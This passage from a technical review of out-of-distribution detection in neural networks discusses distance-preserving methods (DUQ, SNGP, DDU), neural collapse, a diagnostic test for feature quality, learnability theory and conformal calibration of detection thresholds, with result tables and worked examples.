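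The penalty also made training almost four times slower, at 103 seconds per epoch instead of 27. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that DUQ at first failed to produce a reasonable ResNet-50 on either of two larger tasks, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The researchers blamed the gradient penalty, and got DUQ to train after replacing it and carefully tuning the settings.

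### SNGP: spectral normalisation and a Gaussian process

In *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020) constrained the layers themselves. Their method, SNGP, relies on residual connections, which add a block's input to its output, so that the block computes x + g(x). If g never stretches a distance by more than a factor α below 1, any change in x changes g(x) by at most α times as much, which can offset or add to the change in x. The block therefore multiplies every distance by a factor between 1 − α and 1 + α. For a stack of L blocks, the limits are (1 − α)^L and (1 + α)^L.

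Spectral normalisation keeps α small. The largest singular value of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. SNGP estimates this value after each training step and, if the estimate exceeds a chosen limit c, multiplies the matrix by c divided by the estimate. For example, if the estimate is 3 and c is 0.9, all the weights shrink to 30% of their size.

SNGP also replaces the last layer with a Gaussian process, a model whose predictions become less certain further from the training data. The logits at two feature vectors have a prior covariance of exp(−r²/2), where r is the distance between the vectors. With a single noise-free training example, the variance of the logit at distance r from it is 1 − exp(−r²), which is 0.22 at a distance of 0.5, 0.63 at 1 and 0.9999 at 3. SNGP averages the softmax over the possible logits, so a high variance makes the class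 probabilities more equal.

An exact Gaussian process needs a matrix with one row and one column per training image. SNGP approximates the process with 1,024 random features. Van Amersfoort and colleagues (2021) argue that the uncertainty of such an approximation shrinks as the training set grows, even where there are no data. They fitted SNGP to points on a line with a gap in the middle. With 1,000 points, SNGP was very uncertain in the gap, but with a million it was as certain there as near the data. Their alternative, DUE, keeps the spectral normalisation but summarises the training data with a few learned reference points.

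Liu, Lin and colleagues tested each part of SNGP on a Wide ResNet. The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve as a percentage. Higher values are better, but they also depend on the proportion of OOD inputs, so only numbers in the same column are comparable.

| Method | CIFAR-10, house numbers | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, house numbers | CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
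| Ordinary network | 78.1 | 83.5 | 88.2 | 74.5 |
| Spectral normalisation only | 97.4 | 85.9 | 87.9 | 74.5 |
| Gaussian process only | 97.6 | 88.7 | 87.6 | 74.6 |
| SNGP | 99.0 | 90.5 | 92.3 | 80.1 |
| DUQ | 97.3 | 85.4 | 87.8 | 73.2 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 96.4 | 88.8 | 88.8 | 78.0 |

With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution set, the two parts helped only when combined. This is good evidence for their argument that a distance-based output works better when the layers below it preserve distances.

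### DDU: the same constraint with class Gaussians

In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) asked whether the special output layers were necessary. Their method, DDU, is similar to Lee and colleagues' original detector.

1. Train an ordinary softmax classifier with residual connections and spectral normalisation.
2. Fit a Gaussian to the feature vectors of each class, with a separate mean and covariance matrix.
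3. Add up the densities of all classes at the new feature vector z, weighted by how common each class is. The OOD score is −log Σ_c π_c p_c(z).
4. If the density is high enough, use the entropy of the softmax probabilities to judge whether the input is ambiguous.

The last step separates two kinds of uncertainty, ambiguity and unfamiliarity. A handwritten 3 that could be an 8 is ambiguous but familiar, so it should get a high density and a high entropy. DUQ places such a digit between two centroids, where it can look as unfamiliar as an OOD input.

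Mukhoti and colleagues also changed the architecture to lose less information. An ordinary ReLU turns both −1 and −100 into zero, while their leaky ReLU turns them into −0.01 and −1. Where the network shrinks its feature grid, they average neighbouring positions so that every pixel can affect the result.

They trained networks on digits, many of them ambiguous, and used photographs of clothing as OOD inputs. The densities of the digits and the clothing overlapped on two older types of network without residual connections, but not on a ResNet-18 with spectral normalisation. The table gives AUROC in percent for their tests on photographs. "SN" stands for spectral normalisation, and VGG-16 is a convolutional network without residual connections.

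| Network and score | CIFAR-10, house numbers | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | CIFAR-100, house numbers | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, softmax entropy | 94.44 | 89.39 | 88.42 | 77.42 | 81.53 |
| Wide ResNet with SN, softmax entropy | 94.05 | 90.02 | 89.07 | 85.37 | 82.57 |
| Wide ResNet, class Gaussians | 96.08 | 90.94 | 90.62 | 87.54 | 78.13 |
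| Wide ResNet with SN, class Gaussians (DDU) | 97.86 | 91.34 | 91.07 | 87.53 | 83.13 |
| VGG-16, class Gaussians | 89.25 | 86.55 | 86.78 | 75.65 | 74.32 |
| VGG-16 with SN, class Gaussians | 89.62 | 86.37 | 86.63 | 75.99 | 74.06 |
| SNGP | 94.00 | 91.13 | 89.97 | 85.71 | 78.85 |
| DUQ | 93.71 | 85.92 | 86.83 | – | – |
| Ensemble of five networks, entropy | 97.73 | 92.13 | 90.06 | 79.54 | 82.95 |

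DDU beat SNGP and DUQ in every column. Using a single network, it did about as well as the ensemble. DUQ has no results for CIFAR-100 because it didn't converge, which Mukhoti and colleagues blame on DUQ's loss function rather than the gradient penalty. SNGP's large advantage over an ordinary network on house numbers disappeared when CIFAR-10 was the ID set, although the two papers used different scores and measures.

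On ImageNet, with ImageNet-O as the OOD set, DDU reached 59.4% on a ResNet-50, compared with 50.7% for softmax entropy. DDU's result is better than chance, but Wang and colleagues later measured 80.4% for ordinary Mahalanobis distance on the BiT network.

### How much spectral normalisation contributes

Mukhoti and colleagues concluded from these results that spectral normalisation adds little and that the residual connections probably matter more. With class Gaussians, spectral normalisation improved the Wide ResNet by less than two points in four of the five columns and by five points in the other, CIFAR-100 against Tiny ImageNet.

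Even that gain may not have come from preserving distances. With CIFAR-100 as the ID set, spectral normalisation also raised the AUROC of softmax entropy on house numbers by eight points, and entropy doesn't measure distance to the training data. Accuracy rose slightly too, so the constraint may simply have improved training.

The evidence for residual connections is also weaker than it looks, because it comes from comparing a Wide ResNet with VGG-16, which differ in much more than these connections. The 2021 paper by van Amersfoort and colleagues has the same problem, because its experiment changed the architecture and the constraint together. One Gaussian-process method had an AUROC of 49.8% with an unconstrained VGG-19 and 95.9% with a constrained Wide ResNet.

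Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann (2023) separated the two factors in *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods*. Using DUE and a density-based method, they compared networks with neither constraint, with residual connections alone, and with both. In small examples, residual connections accounted for most of the reduction in collapse. The full constraint could improve detection on simple tasks such as handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, but it made no significant difference on CIFAR-100 or on Camelyon, a set of medical images. It also made classification worse under covariate shift. For instance, a network that had to keep the colour of digits in its features classified recoloured digits less accurately.

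They also tried requiring the network to be able to reconstruct the image from its features, but some features still collapsed completely. Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021) had similarly found in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* that the strength of some of these constraints was only weakly related to detection performance.

### Why the constraint may not prevent collapse

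Spectral normalisation limits how much a layer can stretch distances but doesn't stop it from shrinking them. The matrix that keeps x₁ and erases x₂ has a largest singular value of 1, so a limit of c = 1 leaves it unchanged. Only the residual connection prevents such a layer from erasing x₂, and only if α is below 1. Even then the guarantee is weak in a deep network, since 12 blocks with α = 0.5 could multiply distances by anything from 0.0002 to 130.

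Practical networks often don't meet the condition. Mukhoti and colleagues set c to 3 in their experiments with ambiguous digits, and any limit of 1 or more allows g(x) = −x, which makes the block output zero for every input. SNGP also leaves batch normalisation layers unconstrained. These layers rescale each feature by a learned factor, and van Amersfoort and colleagues found that they could stretch distances by up to about 12 times in trained ResNets. DUE constrains these layers too, but this only limits stretching.

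*Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (2021) shows that, under mild assumptions, residual networks approximately preserve distances between the low-frequency parts of images, which are roughly what remains after blurring. This also appeared to hold on natural images when c was above 1. So the worst case may be rare in practice, but a network could still map an OOD input close to the training data in feature space if the two differ only in fine detail.

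Some designs enforce the lower bound directly. Reversible networks can guarantee it, but they need much more memory and can be hard to train. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) builds both the lower and upper bounds into the network and uses that network in DUQ in place of the gradient penalty.

Even with a guaranteed bound, the designer must choose which distance to preserve. Brightening a CIFAR image by 0.1 at every value moves it by 0.1 × √3,072 = 5.5 in pixel space. Changing a patch of 4 by 4 pixels by 0.5 moves it by 0.5 × √48 = 3.5, although the patch could contain the one detail that makes the object new. Preserving pixel distances would make the brightened image look more unfamiliar than the one with the changed patch.

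Liu, Lin and colleagues anticipated this objection. They define d as a distance that reflects meaning, and argue that the two bounds usually lead a network to preserve it. The upper bound makes the features less sensitive to meaningless changes in pixels, and the lower bound keeps them sensitive to meaningful ones. But spectral normalisation uses ordinary Euclidean distance, as Postels and colleagues point out, and the method adds no information about which changes are meaningful. That information has to come from the training labels and the architecture, as it does in an unconstrained network.

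### Neural collapse

If a classifier keeps training after it gets nearly all its training images right, its features tend towards a pattern called neural collapse. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) describe four parts of this pattern in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*.

- The feature vectors of each class shrink towards their mean.
- The class means, measured from the overall mean, spread out as evenly as possible.
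- The last layer's weights for each class line up with its mean.
- The classifier assigns each input to the class with the nearest mean.

Neural collapse draws together the features of images in the same class, while feature collapse draws together the features of inputs that a detector needs to tell apart. Neural collapse can help a distance-based detector if the features of OOD inputs don't also move towards the class means. Suppose the standard deviation within a class falls from 1 to 0.1 along some direction. If an OOD input stays 5 units from the mean along that direction, its squared Mahalanobis distance rises from 25 to 2,500. If it moves to 0.5 units from the mean, its squared distance is still 25, and if it lands on the mean, the distance is zero.

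Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues (2023) built a post-hoc detector, *NECO*, on this pattern. They hypothesise that neural collapse also affects where OOD inputs land, and use the features' main directions of variation to identify those inputs. They report state-of-the-art results on small and large datasets with several architectures. Haas and colleagues (2023) scaled feature vectors to length one during training. According to Harun and colleagues, this increased neural collapse and separated ID from OOD inputs better.

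Neural collapse may remove details that don't matter for the known classes but would identify a new one. Harun and colleagues tested this by comparing the layers of a VGG network trained on 100 ImageNet classes. Layers with stronger neural collapse detected OOD inputs better (correlation 0.77), but new classifiers trained on those layers' features were worse at recognising unseen classes (correlation −0.60).

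These results are compatible because the tasks need different information. If a network mapped all new classes to one point far from the known ones, a detector could reject them all, but no classifier could tell them apart. The experiment therefore doesn't show that neural collapse makes new classes harder to detect. It also used the energy score instead of a distance, and the layers of a network differ in many ways besides their degree of collapse.

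Other evidence for this worry is mixed. CIDER and PALM both make classes more compact, and both did worse than softmax confidence on near-OOD images for CIFAR-100. But in Ren and colleagues' genomics network, Mahalanobis distance got worse at detecting new bacteria during training, while relative Mahalanobis distance got better. The features still held the information needed for detection, so the loss of detail can't explain that decline.

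Harun and colleagues propose using different layers for the two tasks. In the main part of the network, they add a loss term equal to minus the average logarithm of the distance from each normalised feature vector to its nearest neighbour in the batch. The term rises from 0.7 at a distance of 0.5 to 2.3 at 0.1, so minimising it pushes crowded vectors apart. They also add a small network with fixed weights that encourages neural collapse, and use its output for detection. They report good results on both tasks.

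### Retraining or a better backbone

Developers who can choose the backbone have stronger evidence for good pretraining than for a distance constraint. Charpentier and colleagues trained ResNet-50s to classify CIFAR-100 with different kinds of pretraining. For DUE, the average detection score over five OOD sets was 80.0 without pretraining, 81.7 after pretraining on CIFAR-100 itself and 90.2 after pretraining on ImageNet. Classification accuracy was 72.4%, 76.4% and 82.4%, respectively. Part of the gain in detection may come from familiarity, since the photographs in one of the OOD sets, STL10, were drawn from ImageNet.

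The name or size of the pretraining dataset isn't a sufficient guide, though. *How to train your ViT for OOD Detection* (Müller and Hein, 2024) found that the type of pretraining strongly affects which detector works well with a vision transformer. Fine-tuning also matters, as the two augreg transformers from the same checkpoint showed, so it is worth testing several trained networks before retraining one.

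Feature normalisation during training is a reasonable next step for someone who has to train or fine-tune anyway. It only requires dividing each feature vector by its length, with no need for image pairs or prototypes. T2FNorm (2023) normalises the features during training but computes the OOD score from the unnormalised ones, so their length can still affect the score. Someone with an already trained network can instead use Mahalanobis++, which normalises the features after training.

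A distance constraint makes most sense when no suitable pretrained network exists, for example for an unusual sensor. A residual network with spectral normalisation and class Gaussians is then the simplest version to try, and it avoids DUQ's gradient penalty, which slows training. Classes with fewer images than features will need a pooled or shrunken covariance. The constraint doesn't guarantee that new inputs stay apart, so *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) recommends testing this directly by withholding part of the training data and checking that its features don't collapse onto those of the rest.

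## Finding out whether the features can tell new inputs apart

Withholding some classes and testing a detector on them shows whether it fails, but not why. The features may lack the detail that distinguishes the new inputs, in which case the developer needs a different network. Or the features may contain that detail but the distance gives it too little weight, in which case a different score could help. Li and colleagues devised a test to tell these two problems apart, as part of their broader argument that detectors built only from in-distribution data measure the wrong thing.

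### Low density and a new distribution

By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input x is OOD are proportional to

p(x | OOD) / p(x | ID).

A distance-based detector estimates only the denominator, which is how common inputs like x are in the training distribution. Li and colleagues show with a single feature why this isn't enough. Suppose ID inputs follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and OOD inputs follow one with mean 2 and variance 1. A Mahalanobis detector with the correct mean ranks inputs by x² and has an AUROC of 0.855. Ranking them by x itself gives 0.921, the best possible result for this pair. A detector with its mean set to −100 would rank inputs in practically the same order as x does, even though −100 is very far from the true ID mean.

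If the OOD mean were −2 instead, the detector with the absurd mean would have an AUROC of 0.079, while the correct one would still have 0.855. Measuring distance in both directions is a reasonable compromise when you don't know where the OOD inputs will lie, but a more accurate model of the ID data wouldn't improve it.

Real features can behave this way too. Li and colleagues fitted the usual class Gaussians to a ResNet-50's ImageNet features, then shrank the tied covariance step by step towards the identity matrix. The Gaussians fitted held-out ImageNet images less and less well, but the detector steadily improved at detecting ImageNet-OOD. A developer who chose the shrinkage that best fitted the ID data would have picked the worst detector in the series.

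### Indistinguishable and irrelevant features

Training does little to make a classifier learn details that don't help it separate the known classes. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to 95% accuracy on only three CIFAR-10 classes, airplanes, cats and trucks. With dogs as the OOD class, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. A network can tell cats from vehicles by almost any sign of an animal, and dogs have those signs too. This is feature collapse with ordinary photographs, and Li and colleagues call such features indistinguishable.

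Their other problem arises when the useful directions exist but many other directions obscure their effect on the distance. In the earlier example with 1,000 features, one direction separated the new class almost perfectly, but the distance over all directions had an AUROC of only 0.65. Li and colleagues call the other 999 directions irrelevant features. Relative Mahalanobis distance is meant to cancel such directions using ID data, but we can't tell from ID data which directions a particular kind of OOD input will affect.

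### Measuring the two errors

Their test needs a sample of OOD inputs, so it can diagnose a detector but can't replace one.

1. Compute feature vectors for ID and OOD images, and set some of each aside.
2. Train a linear classifier to separate the ID vectors from the OOD vectors, and measure its AUROC on the held-out ones. The shortfall from 1 is the error due to indistinguishable features.
3. Measure the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance on all directions.
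4. Find the principal components of the ID and OOD features together, meaning the directions along which they vary most. Recompute the distance with the first 32, 64, 128 and 256 components, and keep the best AUROC. The gain over step 3 is the error due to irrelevant features.
5. Attribute any remaining gap between steps 4 and 2 to other causes, such as a poor Gaussian fit.

Suppose Mahalanobis distance has an AUROC of 0.75 with all directions and 0.87 with only the best components, and the linear classifier has an AUROC of 0.92. Of the total error of 0.25, irrelevant features then account for 0.12, indistinguishable features for 0.08 and other causes for 0.05. The 0.12 is a reason to try another score, and the 0.08 is a reason to try another backbone.

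Li and colleagues applied the test to two ResNets, with 18 and 50 layers, and two vision transformers, ViT-S/16 and ViT-B/16, all trained to classify ImageNet-1K. The OOD sets were ImageNet-OOD, Textures and iNaturalist. On the harder sets, even the linear classifier couldn't cleanly separate OOD inputs from ImageNet-1K inputs. Choosing the best components raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. On the two vision transformers, this closed nearly all of the gap between Mahalanobis distance and the linear classifier.

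Relative Mahalanobis distance and ViM, which use only in-distribution data, didn't recover this gain. On ImageNet-OOD, they did better than plain Mahalanobis distance with the ResNets, but about the same or worse with the transformers.

With ViT-S/16, the 32 components chosen using ImageNet-OOD improved detection of that set but made detection of Textures and iNaturalist much worse. Tuning on one kind of OOD input can therefore make a detector worse at recognising another, as also happened when researchers tuned layer weights.

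### Limits of the linear test

A linear classifier can only use differences that lie along a single direction, so its performance isn't a strict upper bound on what a detector can achieve. Li and colleagues nevertheless treat it as a stand-in for the best possible detector and call its error irreducible. In the earlier example, OOD inputs had the same mean as ID inputs but 10% more variance in each of 1,000 directions. Any linear score would have an AUROC of 0.5, while Mahalanobis distance reached about 0.93. A small nonlinear classifier trained on the same vectors would be a useful second check.

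The linear classifier's accuracy can also overstate how well the features tell new inputs apart. If the OOD images come from a different website, the classifier may partly learn differences in cropping or compression, which might not exist between familiar and unfamiliar inputs when the detector is in use.

The share of error blamed on irrelevant features is also approximate. Principal components are ordered by how much the features vary, not by how well they separate ID from OOD, and the test tries only four cut-offs, so a better choice of directions might remove more of the error. Some of this error may also be avoidable without OOD data. Müller and Hein's normalisation improved most networks using only ID data, but Li and colleagues didn't include it in their comparison.

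Even a correct estimate of the irreducible error applies only to one set of features. An earlier layer of the same network may hold the missing detail, or another network may have learned it. The developer can repeat the test on several layers and networks before concluding that the task is too hard.

The dog example would be more convincing with this test. Its AUROC of 0.537 was measured with Mahalanobis distance, and irrelevant features could also make it that low. As evidence of overlap, Li and colleagues plot the first two principal components, where the dogs lie almost entirely among the cats, but the groups could still separate along a component that isn't plotted.

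### When the "new" class was in the training data

When a linear classifier separates new inputs almost perfectly but a distance-based detector does poorly, the benchmark may also be faulty. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) studied a document classifier with memos as the OOD class. A linear classifier separated memos from the other documents perfectly, but Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of only 0.555. Another detector, which measures how the network responds when parts of it are switched off, scored 0.326, far worse than chance.

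The network's training data and the data used to fit the detectors both contained memos, so the detectors correctly treated memos as familiar. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the network, Mahalanobis distance scored 0.937, the other detector 0.911, and the linear classifier 0.985.

Balachandran suggests suspecting such a leak when the linear classifier is almost perfect but the best detector fitted on ID data stays below 0.65. In controlled tests, this rule flagged 18 of 20 leaked classes and only one of 32 clean ones. Among 24 standard benchmark pairs, it flagged only CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, which is hard but not leaked. A flag is therefore a reason to check the class lists, but it doesn't prove there is a leak.

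The gap remained when the data were clean. Across 19 clean settings with images, text and documents, linear classifiers had AUROCs between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector fitted on ID data alone closed the gap. For one topic in a set of newsgroup posts, the detectors scored between 0.51 and 0.60, while the linear classifier scored 0.88. These classifiers used a 77-number summary of the network's responses rather than its feature vectors. The results support the claim that information can be present even when a distance can't capture it.

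### Larger models and more pretraining

Li and colleagues repeated their test on 12 models, the largest of which was a ViT-G/14 trained with DINOv2 on 142 million images. On ImageNet-OOD, the error from indistinguishable features shrank slowly as the models improved, but still exceeded 5 AUROC points for the largest. The best of six common scores always did worse than the linear classifier, and using OOD data to choose the components again recovered much of the difference.

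Li and colleagues conclude that scale alone doesn't solve the problem, but pretraining has produced large gains on some near-OOD tasks. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) used vision transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21K to raise AUROC on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 from the previous best of 85% to 96%. On a genomics task, unsupervised pretraining helped raise AUROC from 66% to 77%. These results fit the idea that CIFAR-100 labels alone don't teach a network everything it needs. They are harder to reconcile with the stronger claim that using supervised models for OOD detection is "fundamentally flawed", made by Li and colleagues, who also recommend extensive pretraining to those who use such models anyway.

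One complication is that pretraining may have shown the network the supposedly new classes. Li and colleagues compared 54 ImageNet classifiers from nine families of architecture, using softmax confidence as the score. AUROC generally rose with classification accuracy. But ImageNet-OOD takes its images from ImageNet-21K, and among networks above about 75% accuracy, those pretrained on ImageNet-21K did much better on it than others of similar accuracy.

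The same concern applies to the result on CIFAR-10, whose common animals and vehicles also appear in ImageNet-21K. This overlap doesn't necessarily make the test unfair, because the developer gets the same benefit if unfamiliar inputs in deployment also resemble the pretraining data. But the result is weak evidence of how well the method detects objects that were also absent from pretraining.

### Hybrid scores and sample outliers

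Hybrid scores such as ViM combine feature distances with logits. Li and colleagues also tried adding a normalised Mahalanobis score to a normalised softmax confidence. The sum improved detection of Textures for some models, but had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. ViM didn't consistently beat the separate scores either. The network computes its logits from the same features, so a hybrid can correct a poor weighting of the features but can't restore detail that the features lack.

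Outlier exposure changes the features themselves. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, introduced the method, which trains a detector on a separate collection of sample outliers. In the version that Li and colleagues tested, the loss is

L = (cross-entropy on ID images) + α × (cross-entropy between equal class probabilities and the predictions on outliers).

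With ten classes, an outlier adds a loss of 2.30 if the network gives each class a probability of 0.1, and 4.15 if it gives one class 0.91 and the others 0.01 each. Training therefore makes the network less confident on outliers, and for this the network must learn features that distinguish them from ID images.

Hendrycks and colleagues reported that outlier exposure significantly improved detection on image and text tasks, including for kinds of outlier absent from training. Li and colleagues confirmed part of this with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Detection improved on most of their six OOD sets but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the photographs they used as outliers.

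It also lowered the classifier's accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, and lowered it by more than 10% on images of known classes with changes such as blur or noise. A network that has learned to be unsure about a wide range of images may also become unsure about changed images of the classes it knows.

A few outliers can help a lot if they come from the right classes. Fort and colleagues raised AUROC on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 to 98.7% with one image from each OOD class (10 in total), and to 99.46% with ten from each (100 in total). This approach requires knowing in advance which OOD classes will appear.

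Li and colleagues show that a network can miss some outliers when the sample outliers are less representative. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with an extra "other" class containing cups and skyscrapers. It correctly put bottles and cans in the "other" class, since they resemble cups, but failed on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like anything in that class.

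### What learning theory rules out

Experiments can't show whether a better algorithm would solve the problem. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied this question mathematically in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*. In their setup, the algorithm gets labelled ID examples but no OOD examples, and doesn't know what share of test inputs will be OOD. They call detection learnable over a collection of possible ID and OOD distributions if some algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest achievable error as the number of examples grows. The same rate must hold for every pair of distributions.

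Overlap between ID and OOD inputs can make it impossible to learn the best detection rule from ID data alone. Suppose ID inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 2, and OOD inputs between 1 and 3. Inputs between 1 and 2 could be either. If 10% of test inputs are OOD, the best rule accepts everything up to 2 and misclassifies 5% of inputs. If 90% are OOD, that rule misclassifies 45%, and the best rule instead rejects everything above 1. The ID training data look the same in both cases, so collecting more of them doesn't help the algorithm choose between the rules.

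Fang and colleagues proved that, except in trivial cases, no algorithm is guaranteed to reach the best possible error on all possible distributions. A detector can still be useful without that guarantee, as in the example, where distance from the ID mean has an AUROC of 0.75.

Removing the overlap isn't enough. Fang and colleagues also proved that detection is still not learnable over all non-overlapping pairs if three conditions hold:

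- The available decision rules have limited flexibility (a finite VC dimension), as those of a fixed neural network generally do.
- Some rule could reject any given input.
- The rules can accept an unlimited number of different inputs.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extended the analysis to AUROC and found similar limits.

In theory, detection is still learnable in some cases. If the ID and OOD distributions don't overlap, it is learnable when the number of possible inputs is finite and the network is large enough. Digital images meet the first condition, but there are about 10^7398 possible CIFAR images, so this result is of little practical use. If there are only finitely many possible ID distributions and the inputs are bounded, detection is learnable exactly when, for each of those distributions, a single rule can come arbitrarily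 close to the lowest error both on ID inputs and on every possible kind of OOD input.

A more useful case is far-OOD data with a minimum gap between the ID and OOD inputs. Fang and colleagues state that nearest-neighbour detection approaches the best possible result in this case if the inputs lie in a closed, bounded region and the ID classes are learnable. They leave open when it is feasible to detect near-OOD data, which may overlap with ID data.

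Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relaxed the definition of learnability by letting the number of examples needed depend on the distribution. Even then, and with no limit on the decision rules, a lack of overlap wasn't enough to make detection learnable, because infinitely many non-overlapping pairs of distributions are consistent with any finite training set.

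A known minimum gap τ between ID and OOD data makes detection learnable in this weaker sense. In this case, Garov and Chaudhuri's general procedure accepts an input if it lies within τ of a training example, which is nearest-neighbour detection with k = 1. It never accepts an OOD input, because none lies that close to the ID data, and it rejects fewer ID inputs as the training set grows. If the ID data also fit inside a region of known size, the same number of training examples is enough for all such distributions. Sufficiently smooth densities can replace the gap.

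A feature-distance detector can detect an unfamiliar input only if its feature vector is separated from those of familiar inputs. Photographs of cats and dogs differ, but the network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks appears to map many of them to the same region of feature space. More photographs of cats would add points to that region without making the dogs in it easier to detect.

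## Setting the threshold and testing under realistic shift

The developer sets a detector's threshold from the distances of familiar inputs. The data used to fit the detector are unsuitable because their distances are too small. Suppose someone fits one mean and one covariance matrix to 2,000 Gaussian vectors with 1,000 features. The squared distances of those vectors average exactly 1,000, while those of new vectors from the same distribution average about 2,005, because the fit has adapted to chance patterns in the sample. A threshold that accepts 95% of the fitted vectors would therefore reject nearly all new ones.

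With a million training images, this effect almost vanishes. But the network was also trained on those images, and it may place them closer to their class means than it places new images of the same classes. The threshold should therefore be set on images that were used neither to train the network nor to fit the Gaussians.

### Taking a quantile of held-out scores

1. Set aside N ID inputs before training the network and fitting the detector.
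2. Compute their OOD scores and sort them from lowest to highest.
3. Choose α, the share of ID inputs that the detector may reject.
4. Multiply (1 − α) by (N + 1) and round up. The score at that rank is the threshold, and the detector rejects every input that scores higher.

With 1,000 held-out images and α = 0.05, the product is 950.95, so the threshold is the 951st-lowest score.

This rule comes from conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods that turn scores into error guarantees. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) uses it to calibrate an OOD threshold. The guarantee assumes that the held-out inputs and the new input are exchangeable, meaning every ordering of them is equally likely. A new ID input is then equally likely to have any of the 1,001 possible ranks. Of those ranks, 50 lie above the threshold, so the probability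 of a false alarm is 50/1,001, or just under 5%. The features don't have to be Gaussian for this to hold.

Adding one to N matters when there are few held-out inputs. With 20 inputs, the plain 95% quantile is the 19th-lowest score, and a new ID input exceeds it with probability 2/21, or 9.5%. The corrected rule uses the 20th-lowest, which lowers this probability to 4.8%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), which detects robot failures, uses the plain quantile and therefore treats its error level as approximate.

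*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the same guarantee for outlier detection in general. The guarantee limits only false alarms, and how many OOD inputs the detector catches still depends on the score.

### How uncertain the threshold is

The 5% is an average over all the calibration sets a developer might have collected. The set actually collected may contain too few unusual images, which makes the threshold too low, or too many, which makes it too high. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)* (Novello, Dalmau and Andeol, 2024) applies an earlier result that gives the exact distribution of the true false-alarm rate over different calibration sets. It is a Beta distribution with parameters ℓ and N + 1 − ℓ, where ℓ is (N + 1)α rounded down. For a target of 5%, the formula gives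 these ranges.

| Held-out ID inputs | Range that contains the true false-alarm rate for 95% of calibration sets |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.6% to 9.9% |
| 1,000 | 3.7% to 6.4% |
| 10,000 | 4.6% to 5.4% |

Novello and his co-authors checked the formula on 530,000 extra house-number images. They split the images into 53 calibration sets of 10,000, used each set to choose a threshold for a 10% false-alarm rate, and measured the actual rate on all the other images. The 53 measured rates closely followed the predicted distribution.

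A developer who needs a guarantee for their particular calibration set can use a higher threshold. With 1,000 images, taking the 960th-lowest score instead of the 951st gives about 90% confidence that the true false-alarm rate is at most 5%. The average false-alarm rate then falls to 4.1%, but the detector misses more OOD inputs. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) points out that most earlier work lacks such a guarantee, and calculates how large a calibration set must be to provide one.

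Published results have the same problem, because researchers estimate FPR95 and AUROC from finite test sets. Novello and colleagues propose corrected versions of both that are very unlikely to overstate a detector's performance.

### A robot that overfitted its calibration data

A small calibration set can make a distance-based detector look better than it is. Ho, Ginting and colleagues (2026), in *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection*, tested several scores for a robot that films gauges in an office and on an industrial site. They trained one network to predict the next frame in videos of successful inspections and another to predict it in videos of known failures, such as a partly hidden gauge. The detector calls a video out-of-distribution (OOD) if its score exceeds both networks' thresholds.

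Ho and her co-authors set the thresholds with 45 videos of successes and 37 of failures. They gave each video a single score, the highest of any pair of frames, because neighbouring frames look nearly the same and counting each one separately would have greatly exaggerated the amount of data. With 45 independent videos and a 5% target, the true false-alarm rate could still plausibly lie anywhere from 0.5% to 11.8%.

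Mahalanobis distance caught all 53 OOD test videos, which showed shadows, glare or blur, at every threshold tested. But it was prone to overfitting the calibration set. An unstable covariance inverse can make the detector reject a successful inspection only because it looks different from earlier ones. Shrinkage and dropping directions made the distance more stable, but also removed much of the difference between normal and OOD videos.

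A score that measures the distance between the predicted and actual features of the next frame gave more reliable results. With the threshold at the 90% quantile, it detected 91% of the out-of-distribution videos and correctly classified 91% of the successes and 92% of the failures.

A detector that rejected all new footage would also catch every OOD video, so catching them all is weak evidence that Mahalanobis distance works. The reported accuracy on normal videos doesn't rule out this possibility, because it apparently doesn't come from counting test videos. It is exactly 90%, 95% and 100% at the 90%, 95% and 100% quantiles, but 90% of 45 videos would be 40.5 videos.

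### How many alarms are correct

Even a well-calibrated detector can raise mostly false alarms, because OOD inputs are usually rare. Müller and Hein measured a mean FPR95 of 34.9% for Mahalanobis++ on 44 ImageNet networks. At that rate, if 100 of 10,000 inputs are OOD, the detector catches about 65 of them. It also rejects 5% of the 9,900 ID inputs, which makes 495 false alarms. Only 65 of the 560 alarms, or about 12%, are correct.

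| OOD inputs among 10,000 | OOD inputs caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 500 | 1.3% |
| 100 | 65 | 495 | 12% |
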